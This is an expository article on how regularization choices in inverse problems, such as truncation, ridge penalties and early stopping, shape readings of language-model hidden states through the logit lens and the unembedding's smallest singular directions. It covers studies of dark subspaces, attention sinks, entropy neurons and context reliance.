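# How regularization choices shape what is read from a model's internal representations

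## Why reading a model's internals is an inverse problem

Interpretability researchers study neural networks by examining the numbers inside them as well as their outputs. In a language model, those numbers are mostly vectors, lists of several hundred to several thousand values that nobody can understand just by looking at them. Researchers therefore use mathematical procedures to turn a vector into something readable, such as a ranked list of words or an estimate of whether the text concerns a legal dispute. Many of these procedures have a setting that the researcher has to choose, and a different choice can change the reading of the same vector, sometimes enough to change which word or concept comes first.

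The vectors belong to a transformer, the type of network behind current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, also called an activation. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. As the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out, each block computes an update from the current vector x and adds it on:

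x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, the hidden state at any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks at that position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state h by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product W_U h is a list of logits, one score per token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token. W_U has many more rows than columns. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and an estimated hidden state of around 4,600 numbers, a ratio of more than twenty to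 one.

A probe is a different tool that doesn't use the unembedding. The researcher collects hidden states from many texts, labels each state with some property, and fits a small, usually linear, model to predict the label from the state. *StructLens* (2026) describes earlier studies that trained probes to test whether representations encode information such as a sentence's syntactic tree.

### Forward and inverse problems

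The lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) define a forward mapping F that takes the object of interest x to a measurement y = F(x). The inverse problem is to find x from y. For example, if we know the temperature at every point of a metal rod now, we can use physics to predict the temperatures an hour later. The inverse problem is to recover the original temperatures from the later ones. This is much harder because heat spreads out, so quite different starting patterns end up nearly the same.

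Which problem is called "forward", or "direct", is partly a convention. Almasy (2007), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, notes that people usually call whichever problem they studied first the direct one, but that often the more important difference is that the direct problem tends to be well behaved and the inverse problem does not. For a language model, the forward direction is easy to identify because it is the direction the model runs in. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats mapping a text to its hidden states as the forward problem and recovering the text from them as the inverse.

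### Inner products, coefficients and regressions

Much confusion about readings of hidden states comes from treating three calculations as one. Each uses a hidden state and some other vectors to produce a list of numbers that a researcher can sort.

The easiest way to read a hidden state is to take inner products. Each logit is the inner product of the final hidden state with one token's row of W_U, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Researchers do the same with hidden states from earlier layers. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) groups such methods under the name "lenses" and writes the basic one, the logit lens, as a matrix product. This is a forward map, with no λ or cutoff to choose. Each hidden state gives exactly one list of inner products, and the map is stable because an error in the hidden state changes a token's score by at most the length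 of the error times the length of that token's row. The reading can still be wrong because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, multiplying an intermediate state by the unembedding assumes the state is already in the format the output layer expects, which may be false.

Coefficients answer another question: what mixture of token vectors adds up to this hidden state? Here the researcher knows h and solves

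h = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

for the numbers c, where each w is a token's row. That is an inverse problem, and its answers can look nothing like the inner products. Take a made-up vocabulary of three tokens in two dimensions, with "tea" at (1, 0), "milk" at (0, 1) and "chai" at (2, 1), and let the hidden state be (1, 0), which is exactly the vector for "tea". The inner products are 1 for tea, 0 for milk and 2 for chai, so a ranked list puts "chai" first. The coefficients could be 1 for tea and 0 for the rest. They could equally be ½ for chai and −½ for milk, with no tea at all, because half of (2, 1) minus half of (0, 1) is again (1, 0). A whole line of solutions fits perfectly. The one with the smallest sum of squares gives tea ⅓, milk −⅓ and chai ⅓.

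All of these answers are arithmetically correct, because three tokens in two dimensions leave one direction free. Melnyk and Neumayer prove that, in general, the full set of best-fitting solutions consists of any one of them plus every vector in the null space, which is the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. At the sizes given for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the null space has roughly 95,700 dimensions. A sentence such as "this hidden state is composed of these five tokens" therefore depends on an extra rule that the researcher chooses for picking among the solutions, such as fewest tokens, smallest sum of squares, or no negative numbers.

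The reverse problem, recovering the hidden state h from all the logits it produced, can have a unique solution. It has 100,277 equations for about 4,600 unknowns. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) states that the output matrix confines the logits to a space with only as many dimensions as the hidden state. If the columns of W_U are linearly independent, each point in that space comes from exactly one hidden state. Nazir and colleagues use this to recover final hidden states from output probabilities. Softmax discards any constant added to all the logits, so they first take log ratios against a reference token, which gives a linear function of h. As many tokens as h has dimensions should then be enough to determine h, up to multiplication by a fixed matrix.

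They got better results from a random set with 100 extra tokens than from the first tokens in the vocabulary, likely, they suggest, because some of those first tokens have almost linearly dependent vectors. For example, two tokens with nearly the same vector give nearly the same equation. The solution can still be unique in theory, but computing it becomes very sensitive to small errors.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how often the logits lose dimensions of the hidden state entirely. They collected logits for many random prompts and counted the dimensions that the logits fill. For five of the six models they tried, the count matched the size of the hidden state to within one or two. For GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, the count was about 757, so the logits carry practically no information about the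 hidden state along some eleven directions. The count required judgement because, on a computer, the missing dimensions show up as very small numbers instead of exact zeros, and the researchers had to look for the largest gap between small and very small values.

Fitting a regression is also an inverse problem, but it involves a different matrix. To train a linear probe, a researcher stacks N hidden states as the rows of a matrix X, puts the N labels in a vector y, and looks for the unknown weights w that make Xw close to y. How well the data determine w depends on how much the hidden states vary in each direction, which depends on the choice of texts. With 300 labelled sentences and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, w can change in at least 3,796 independent directions without affecting the fit.

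### Existence, uniqueness, stability

The standard test for a well-posed problem goes back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A solution must exist for every possible measurement, be unique, and depend continuously on the data, so that ever smaller changes in the measurement lead to ever smaller changes in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. According to *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri et al., 2026), mathematicians long neglected ill-posed problems because they thought such problems were physically irrelevant and could always be fixed by a better measurement setup. Medical imaging and geophysical prospecting showed that these problems do arise in practice and that better measurements don't always fix them.

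In the readings above, token coefficients fail on uniqueness. Recovering a hidden state from logits fails on existence when the logits contain any error, because the altered logits usually lie outside the low-dimensional subspace that W_U can reach. The conventional way to handle both problems is to choose the solution with the smallest squared error and, if several tie, the shortest of those. The matrix that computes this solution is the pseudoinverse, or Moore–Penrose inverse. It gave the coefficients ⅓, −⅓, ⅓ for tea, milk and chai.

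For matrices of finite size the pseudoinverse is always continuous, so Hadamard's third condition holds in the strict sense and the matter looks settled. It is not, because a continuous map can still magnify errors by a factor of ten thousand. The word for that is ill-conditioned. Dolean and Tabeart (2026), in *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications*, give a two-line example:

x₁ + x₂ = 2

x₁ + 1.0001 x₂ = 2.0001

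The solution is (1, 1). Changing the last number from 2.0001 to 2 changes the solution to (2, 0). The condition number measures this sensitivity by limiting how many times larger the relative error in the answer can be than the relative error in the data. For these two equations it is about 40,000. Dolean and Tabeart stress that no algorithm can suppress the amplification for an ill-conditioned problem, however carefully it handles its own rounding. Avoiding the amplification requires solving a slightly different problem.

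Uniqueness and stability are separate problems, and *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes them for photographs. A camera observes some changes in a scene only weakly, which makes recovering them unstable, and others not at all, which leaves the solution non-unique. A network that sharpens the picture may fill in the unobserved part with convincing detail that its training images made likely. This is legitimate inference from prior experience, but the detail is not recovered from the measurement. The shortest-solution rule fills the unobserved part with zeros, which is just as much an assumption, although it looks more modest.

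### Singular values and the naive solution

The singular value decomposition shows exactly where the amplification comes from. Any matrix A, whatever its shape, has a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … that it sends to perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, stretching or shrinking each one by a factor σ:

A vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ

The v's and u's have length 1, and the factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. The matrix maps each v to the corresponding u, multiplied by the corresponding singular value. The condition number of the matrix is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

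Undoing a multiplication means dividing. To solve Ax = y, take the part of y that lies along uᵢ, divide it by σᵢ, and attach the result to vᵢ:

x = Σ (uᵢ · y / σᵢ) vᵢ

with the sum running over the directions whose singular value is not zero. This is the pseudoinverse written out, and people who work on inverse problems often call it the naive solution. Suppose the data contain an error e. The coefficient along vᵢ then shifts by (uᵢ · e)/σᵢ. With a singular value of 0.001, as Dolean and Tabeart note, an error component of 0.001 shifts the coefficient by a full 1. The coefficients that the data determine worst are the ones that errors disturb most.

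*Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2025), a teaching article, illustrates this with blurred barcodes. Blurring nearly erases the finest stripes, so they have tiny singular values. Undoing the blur means dividing by those values, which amplifies any measurement error with the same fine pattern until it dominates the reconstruction.

### Truncation and the ridge penalty

Regularization changes the naive solution so that badly determined directions count for less. In the most common methods this amounts to multiplying each term by a filter factor fᵢ between 0 and 1:

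x = Σ fᵢ (uᵢ · y / σᵢ) vᵢ

A factor of 1 keeps a direction as the naive solution had it, and 0 removes it.

Truncation uses only those two values. The researcher picks a number k, keeps the k largest singular values with factor 1 and drops the rest. The ridge or Tikhonov penalty is gradual. Instead of minimizing the squared error alone, it minimizes

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖²

so that long solutions cost something. Working through the algebra with the singular value decomposition gives the filter factor

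fᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

which is close to 1 when σᵢ² is much larger than λ, exactly ½ when they are equal, and close to 0 when σᵢ² is much smaller. Dolean and Tabeart call ridge a smoothed version of truncation for this reason. The two names reflect two trades. Statisticians meet the method as ridge regression, and Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, present it in their chapter on linear regression, while the inverse-problems literature credits Andrey Tikhonov. The formula is the same.

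There is also a filter that nobody writes down as one. Start from zero, improve the fit by gradient descent with a fixed step size ω, and stop after k steps. The filter factor, which follows from the version that Melnyk and Neumayer give under the name Landweber regularization, is

fᵢ = 1 − (1 − ωσᵢ²)^k

Gradient descent fits directions with large singular values within a few steps, but takes thousands to fit those with small ones. A researcher who trains a linear probe without a penalty and stops when it seems good enough has therefore still regularized it. The number of training steps controls the strength of the regularization, as λ does with an explicit penalty.

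Here λ multiplies the squared length of the solution, and this penalty is added to a plain sum of squared errors. Some published values follow other conventions and need converting before they are used. The barcode article writes the penalty as λ², so its 0.1 is 0.01 here. If a program averages the squared error over N examples instead of summing it, its λ has to be multiplied by N, so with 10,000 examples, 0.01 becomes 100. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the data, because it is determined by the size of λ relative to the squared singular values σ² of X. Multiplying every hidden state in X by ten makes every σ² a hundred times larger, so the same λ is a hundred times smaller relative to them.

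### A three-component example

Suppose a matrix has singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.01, and the true answer, measured along the three singular directions, is (1, 0.9, 1). The exact data are then (1, 0.45, 0.01). If an error of 0.02 gets into the last entry, the researcher has (1, 0.45, 0.03). That error is less than 2 percent of the length of the data vector.

| Setting | First | Second | Third | Largest |
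|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | first and third tie |
| Naive solution | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | third |
| Truncation, k = 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | first |
| Ridge, λ = 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 | third |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 | first |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.03 | first |

As λ increases, the first two components hardly change, while the third falls from 3 to 0 and stops being the largest at λ ≈ 0.0002. Under gradient descent with step size 1, the third component grows instead, overtaking the first after about 4,050 steps.

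Every row below the first has the wrong value for the third component. The naive solution makes it three times too large, and truncation removes it, although its true size is the same as the first component's. A researcher who reported from the naive solution that "the model relies chiefly on component three" would be describing an amplified error, and one who reported from the truncated solution that component three plays no part would be describing the effect of the cutoff. Melnyk and Neumayer make the same distinction for any regularized answer, splitting its error into a data error (noise that gets through the filter) and an approximation error (signal that the filter suppresses). For the third component, the naive solution has a data error of 2 and no approximation error. At λ = 0.01, the data error is 0.02 and the approximation error is 0.99.

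Setting λ = 0.0002 happens to return almost exactly the true value of 1, because the filter then keeps a third of a number that is three times too big. The data alone don't show that this setting is the right one. The formal rules for choosing λ all require either knowledge of the noise or an assumption about it.

Researchers usually look at token scores or probe weights, which mix contributions from all the singular directions, rather than at the component along each direction. One inflated component can therefore push a group of unrelated tokens to the top of a list, and deleting a component can remove a group that belonged there. Combining the filter factors into a single matrix, called the resolution matrix, shows how the method mixes and shrinks the true answer.

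### What plays the part of noise

In the barcode example the noise comes from a scanner. A researcher studying a neural network can read the hidden state directly, and running the model again on the same text gives the same numbers or very nearly. Rounding is the only measurement error in the ordinary sense. It can matter, because the bfloat16 number format, one of several low-precision formats that Dolean and Tabeart discuss, stores only 7 binary digits after the leading one, so any value can be off by up to 0.4 percent. The larger problem is usually that the equation Ax = y describes the model only approximately. The part of y that Ax leaves out is divided by σ, exactly as scanner noise would be.

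In the familiar case, the sample is finite, so a probe's weights depend on which texts went into X. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found "emotional" regions in a dead fish. It reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the model's hidden states still correlated with sentiment at the usual 5 percent level, because the analysis tested many directions and deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. Adding that correction removes the effect.

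If a researcher fits the wrong form of relation between hidden state and label, even the best fit has a systematic error that more data won't remove. Applying the final unembedding to a middle layer causes the same problem when that layer stores its information in another form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this misspecification, as distinct from estimation error, and describes two other problems. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, as when the same representation can be read as tea or as half of chai minus half of milk. The quantity measured may also not be the one that the claim is about. When many explanations fit, the paper recommends restricting which ones are allowed, for example through regularization, and asks researchers to report that restriction as an assumption.

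Nonlinearity is a common kind of mismatch. The layers between a middle layer and the output each contain operations that no single matrix can reproduce. A researcher can replace these layers with their best linear approximation around one hidden state, which works for small changes to that state. The approximation error, which acts as noise in the inverse problem, grows as the changes get larger.

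The last source of disturbance is content unrelated to the question. A hidden state is a sum of everything the earlier blocks added, including the token's identity and position, the topic, the grammar, and perhaps the language. A researcher studying only sentiment has to treat the rest as disturbance, even though it is real information. Topic and sentiment are correlated in film reviews, so the disturbance can line up with the direction the researcher wants to measure, and collecting more film reviews will not average it away.

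This makes the usual advice harder to follow. Kirisits and colleagues give the rule of thumb that noisier data call for a larger regularization parameter, which is enough to start with if the data come from a scanner of known accuracy. But there is no accuracy figure for a hidden state, and what counts as noise in it depends on the question being asked.

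## Reading hidden states through the unembedding and its smallest singular values

The simplest way to read a hidden state from the middle of a language model is to treat it as the last one. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) did this with GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens. The method takes the hidden state after some layer, applies the model's final normalization, which rescales every hidden state to a standard size, and multiplies the result by the unembedding W_U. Softmax then gives a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

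In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's eventual answer usually ranked near the top, and the later layers mostly refined it. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one layer ranked "oreceptor" first, but later layers ranked "oregressive" first. In another text, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model must have kept a usable copy of the word somewhere, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the hidden states contain.

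The lens works because each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the layers in a common format. This isn't guaranteed, because a model could rotate its hidden state at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. Its output would be the same, but the lens would return meaningless results. Fitted lenses are designed to correct for such changes of format. Even when the format is right, the lens gives some directions in the hidden state far more weight than others.

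### How the lens weights each direction

With the singular value decomposition, the logits that the lens computes are

W_U h = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · h) uᵢ

The lens multiplies the component of h along each singular direction by the corresponding singular value, whereas the naive solution of an inverse problem divides by it. If two components of h have the same size and their singular values are 50 and 5, the first adds a component to the logit vector that is ten times as long as the second's. These singular values are set by training rather than chosen by the researcher.

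The effect is large in practice. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, measured how much of the final-layer hidden state lies along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the component along these directions had 58 percent of the hidden state's length but produced only 25 percent of the logits' length. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77 percent and 11 percent. A researcher who looks only at the logits would therefore underestimate how much of the hidden state lies along these directions.

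### Spectral bands and the "dark" subspace

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied what the lens is most likely to miss. Cancedda sorted the singular directions of W_U in Meta's LLaMA-2 models from largest to smallest singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands. Cancedda calls the last band, the bottom 5 percent, the "dark" subspace, after the dark matter that astronomers detect only indirectly. The 5 percent cutoff comes from the choice of twenty bands, and with ten bands the dark subspace would have been twice as large.

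To test an initial guess that models store long-range information in the dark subspace, where it won't interfere with the next token, Cancedda removed bands from the residual stream after one layer at a time. The test measured the loss, the average negative log probability of the actual next token, on 405 English prompts. Removing the dark band after early layers raised the loss considerably, because it disrupted attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens available to it, even when none is relevant, and heads put the surplus on the first token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feed-forward block writes a long, almost entirely dark vector into the first token's hidden state, and this vector attracts the surplus attention. Because the vector is dark, whatever the heads copy from it barely changes the logits.

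A swap experiment supported this account. Cancedda exchanged dark components between different texts at the same token position. The first token is the same in every text, so its hidden state stayed intact while every other position received a component from the wrong text. With these swaps, the dark band made no sharp difference to the loss. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, the sharp difference returned. Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace serves mainly to make attention sinks possible. With the dark subspace kept, removing the five bands just above it (a quarter of all directions) after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

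### The effective null space is smaller

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, also studied the bottom of the spectrum, but used a different cutoff. They examined entropy neurons, units in the last feed-forward block that have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. It is odd that training preserves such units, since it usually penalizes large weights.

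Entropy neurons act through the final normalization, which divides the hidden state by its overall scale. An entropy neuron makes the hidden state larger along directions that W_U maps to nearly zero. The normalization then divides everything else by a larger number, so all the logits move closer together and the model becomes less confident, but the ranking of tokens stays the same. Suppose the top token leads the next by 4 logits, which makes it about 55 times as likely. If the scale doubles, the lead falls to 2 and the ratio to about 7.

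To measure how much of each neuron's effect passes through the normalization scale, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the neuron at its average value, once letting the scale respond and once holding it constant. The scale accounted for about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma.

Stolfo and colleagues call the directions that W_U maps nearly to zero its effective null space. In GPT-2 Small, the boundary of this space is visible as a sharp drop in the 768 singular values, which, sorted from largest to smallest, fall almost to zero around index 755. That leaves about 13 directions, of which they used 12. Carlini and colleagues, working only from the model's logits, had found about eleven dimensions missing. The 5 percent rule would give 38 directions for the same model, including about 25 from above the drop, where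 W_U still has an appreciable effect.

For the larger models, Stolfo and colleagues used the bottom 1 percent of singular directions. In LLaMA-2 7B this gives 40 directions, whereas Cancedda's band in the same matrix has 205. The difference matters because Stolfo and colleagues score each neuron by the fraction of its output vector's length that falls inside the chosen subspace. A random vector of 4,096 numbers has about 10 percent of its length in 40 directions and 22 percent in 205, so a score of 20 percent would be twice the random level with the smaller subspace but slightly below it with the larger one. The clearest entropy neurons lie almost wholly at the bottom of the spectrum and would stand out with either subspace, but borderline ones might not.

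Researchers also can't count on finding a gap in the singular values. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout generally lowered the singular values, and it lowered the ten or so smallest the most. Whether a model has a clear effective null space may therefore depend on its training.

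### Context reliance in 205 directions

Cancedda left open what the dark subspace does at tokens other than the first. Kuleshova and colleagues then tested whether models use it when they answer from a supplied text instead of from memory. Their main test used NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages that give a wrong answer in place of the right one. One passage has Gyanendra of Nepal playing Crocodile Dundee, whereas a model answering from memory would name Paul Hogan. The score is the share of examples in which the model gives the passage's answer a higher average log probability than the remembered one.

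In layers 20 to 23, the intervention shuffles the dark components among a text's token positions, then rescales each hidden state to its original norm. It excludes the first token to preserve the attention sink. Both models have 4,096-dimensional hidden states, and the dark subspace is again the bottom 5 percent, or 205 directions. The shuffle cut the NQ-Swap score from 0.88 to 0.22 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

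Shuffling parts of a hidden state could damage a model in a general way, so Kuleshova and colleagues ran a control that shuffled directions from the middle of the spectrum, using just enough of them to raise the loss on Wikipedia text by the same amount as the dark shuffle did. The control scores were 0.81 for Qwen and 0.87 for Llama. On yes/no questions that models have to answer from memory, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan, the pattern reversed in Qwen. The dark shuffle lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.99, while the control lowered it to 0.83. Neither shuffle changed Llama's score on those questions.

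This is good evidence that the dark shuffle specifically affects the use of context, at least in Qwen. The control shuffled enough middle directions to match the general damage, which took 2,648 in Qwen and 1,046 in Llama, rather than the 205 in the dark shuffle. It therefore answers the objection that any equally harmful shuffle would do the same, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the length of the dark component.

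The result conflicts with Cancedda's less than it may seem to. Cancedda's swap experiment measured average loss on ordinary text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that dark interventions away from the first and last layers mostly leave that loss close to normal. The interventions harm performance on tasks where the model has to get the answer from earlier in the text. When Qwen had to copy random tokens, for example, intervening at many of the layers they tried reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

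They also repeated the Qwen experiment with smaller subspaces. For layers 20 to 23 the scores were:

| Dark directions shuffled | NQ-Swap | ConflictQA | Cities (from memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 205 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

The sign of the NQ-Swap effect doesn't depend on the cutoff, but its size does. The effect is still growing at 205 directions, so these results give no reason to think the relevant subspace ends there. With the 1 percent rule (about 41 directions), the researchers would have reported a moderate effect on NQ-Swap and almost none on ConflictQA, a second set of questions with misleading passages.

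Kuleshova and colleagues then built a detector for answers that a source text does not support. It combines the fraction of a hidden state's length that is dark with a score for reliance on memory. They tried subspaces of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions, along with different layers and weights, and used the settings that worked best on validation data rather than the earlier 5 percent. For users who can't tune the detector, they suggest a subspace of 1.5 to 3 percent of the hidden state's dimensions. Tuning is a good way to build a detector, since separate test data can show whether it works. But it means that "dark space" in the paper refers to subspaces of several sizes, and the best size for detection isn't evidence for a boundary inside the model. A comparison at equal size does support the choice of region. With 64 directions, the dark fraction alone scored 0.72 for LLaMA-2 7B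 on one question-answering set, where 0.5 is chance, against 0.50 for middle directions and 0.52 for random ones.

### Why a small change in the logits can change the prediction

Attention sinks, entropy neurons and context use all involve some route other than the direct one from a direction to the logits, so they leave open the possibility that the direct route is negligible because the singular values are small. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested this at the final hidden state, where no later layer can respond to a change.

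Xu used ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu took the component of the final hidden state in the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in random subspaces and rescaled those changes to the same length. The main comparison also held the normalization scale fixed, so the replacement could not affect the output by changing that scale, as entropy neurons do.

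The two main measurements were logit distance and prediction change. Logit distance is the squared length of the change in the logits, after subtracting any amount that all tokens share. Prediction change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Changes in the bottom band had a smaller logit distance than random changes, as expected from their singular values, but their prediction change was several times larger in every model (3.5 times in Qwen3-8B). Bottom-band changes replaced the most probable token in 25 to 48 percent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 percent for random changes.

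Xu explains this with the sentence "She poured the milk into the ___", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Suppose each has a probability of one half. Raising the logit for "cup" by 1 and lowering the one for "glass" by 1 gives a logit distance of 2 and shifts the probabilities to 88 and 12 percent. The same two changes applied to a pair of tokens that nobody would put there also give a logit distance of 2, and the prediction hardly moves. For small changes δ in the logits, the two measures are

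logit distance = (1/V) Σ (δₛ − δₜ)²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ pₛ pₜ (δₛ − δₜ)²

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens s and t, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p is a token's probability. The logit distance counts every pair equally, and almost all pairs consist of implausible tokens. The prediction change depends almost entirely on the few plausible ones.

After the average row of W_U is subtracted from every row, σᵢ² is the sum over all tokens of the squared component of their rows along vᵢ. A direction that strongly affects only a few tokens can therefore have a small singular value. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Along one singular direction, "cup" has the value 3, "glass" has −3 and every other token has 0, so the singular value is √18, or about 4. Along another, half the tokens, including both "cup" and "glass", have 0.1 and the other half have −0.1, so the singular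 value is about 32. Moving the hidden state one unit along the first direction multiplies the odds of "cup" against "glass" by about 400, while moving it along the second leaves those odds unchanged. Truncating the smallest singular values would drop the first direction and keep the second.

To find where in the spectrum this happens, Xu computed the prediction change per unit of logit distance for each of twenty bands and divided it by the same ratio for random changes. Xu calls the result the consequence spectrum. It stays within about a factor of two of 1 over most bands, then rises steeply over the last few and peaks at the bottom band in every model. Small singular values alone can't produce this rise, because σ cancels out of the ratio for a single direction. The ratio rises because the probable tokens differ more in those bands. The bottom band contains several times its proportional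 5 percent of the squared difference between the rows of the two leading candidates. Most of that excess also appears for pairs of common tokens drawn without regard to context, and the context adds a smaller part.

The bottom band's effect on the loss varies a good deal between documents. In the median document it is about the same as a random change's, and the tenth of documents with the largest excess accounts for most of the total. Removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band in nine of the ten models, though it did so by making large changes to the logits.

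Xu then truncated the unembedding, replacing the components along 5, 10 or 20 percent of its directions with their averages. Truncation by singular value almost always moved the logits less than random truncation, but it raised the loss more in every model at all three levels. At 20 percent, the extra loss compared with random truncation ranged from 0.11 to 1.24 nats (units of natural-log probability). Ranking the same directions by their estimated effect on the prediction gave a loss 0.07 to 0.28 nats lower than random truncation, so the extra loss comes from choosing directions by singular value alone rather than from truncation itself.

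The result here also depends on how success is measured. Hu and colleagues, whose hallucination detector HARP removes the bottom 5 percent of directions, reported that the top-ranked tokens largely stay in place. Xu applied the same removal to Llama-3.1-8B with different texts and scoring, and the top token stayed first in 47 percent of documents, compared with 68 percent after random removals of equal length.

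### A small singular value is not a sign of noise

A researcher using the logit lens already has the hidden state and can compute its component along any vᵢ directly, to the precision of the stored numbers. This involves no division by σ, so a small singular value does not amplify error. In the barcode example it does, and components with small singular values are worth discarding because their recovered values are mostly error. Dropping a direction in the logit lens is instead a judgement about its importance, and the experiments above show that the singular value is a poor guide to importance.

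The noise argument does apply when a researcher has only the logits and wants to recover the hidden state, as in the work of Nazir and colleagues. Even then, 5 percent is not an obvious cutoff. In Xu's models, the average squared singular value in the bottom band is 0.31 to 0.41 of the overall average, so inverting a typical direction in that band amplifies an error less than twice as much as inverting a direction of overall average strength. The directions that cause serious trouble are those with singular values close to zero, and only the two Qwen models have any, with two in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B. These directions accounted for 43 and 38 percent, respectively, of the squared length of Xu's changes. When Xu left them out, the bottom band's prediction change rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times random in the larger model and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in the smaller one. The "bottom 5 percent"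 can thus include a handful of directions that barely affect the output and two hundred that affect it quite strongly.

Small singular values can also matter in a model's other weight matrices. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) removed one tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of a given type in a Pythia model. Removing the smallest tenth from the feed-forward matrices hurt the model's predictions more than removing some of the middle tenths. The attention-output matrices were much less sensitive to removal. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on a question-answering task made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing it after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply.

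### Cutting where there is no gap

The singular value decomposition itself creates a separate difficulty with the cutoff. If two singular values are exactly equal, the matrix determines the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ but not their individual directions. Any rotation of v₁ and v₂ within that plane, with the matching rotation of u₁ and u₂, gives an equally valid decomposition of the same matrix.

Nearly equal values give directions that are unique but fragile. Take the matrix

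[1.003, 0]
[0, 1]

whose singular directions are the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.0015 turns the singular directions by 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.1 instead, the same change turns them by about a tenth of a degree. For small angles the turn is roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between the singular values. Cutting between two close values means deciding to keep one direction and discard the other when a slightly different matrix would have offered a different pair.

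The gap of 0.003 is realistic, since in all ten of Xu's models the largest singular value in the bottom 5 percent is within 0.3 percent of the next larger one. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the drop separates the dozen or so smallest singular values from the rest. A small change in the matrix may mix their directions freely with one another but won't mix them much with the others, so the subspace they span is stable.

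Deliberate choices can also change the matrix. Before computing the decomposition, a researcher has to decide whether to subtract the average row of W_U and whether to multiply in the learned weights of the final normalization. Both steps are reasonable, and both alter the singular directions. Xu's main result held for most models when Xu used the raw matrix instead. In Pythia-70M it reversed, and changes in the bottom band altered the prediction only 0.71 times as much as random changes did.

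An unstable edge mostly affects the directions close to the cutoff, so a finding about a whole band can still hold, as Xu's did in the other nine models. A finding about one direction inside a run of nearly equal singular values is much weaker. A researcher could multiply that direction by W_U and name it after an obvious theme in the resulting tokens, but a small rotation within the group would give a different list of tokens from practically the same matrix.

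## Inverting weight matrices to decode queries, keys and symbolic structure

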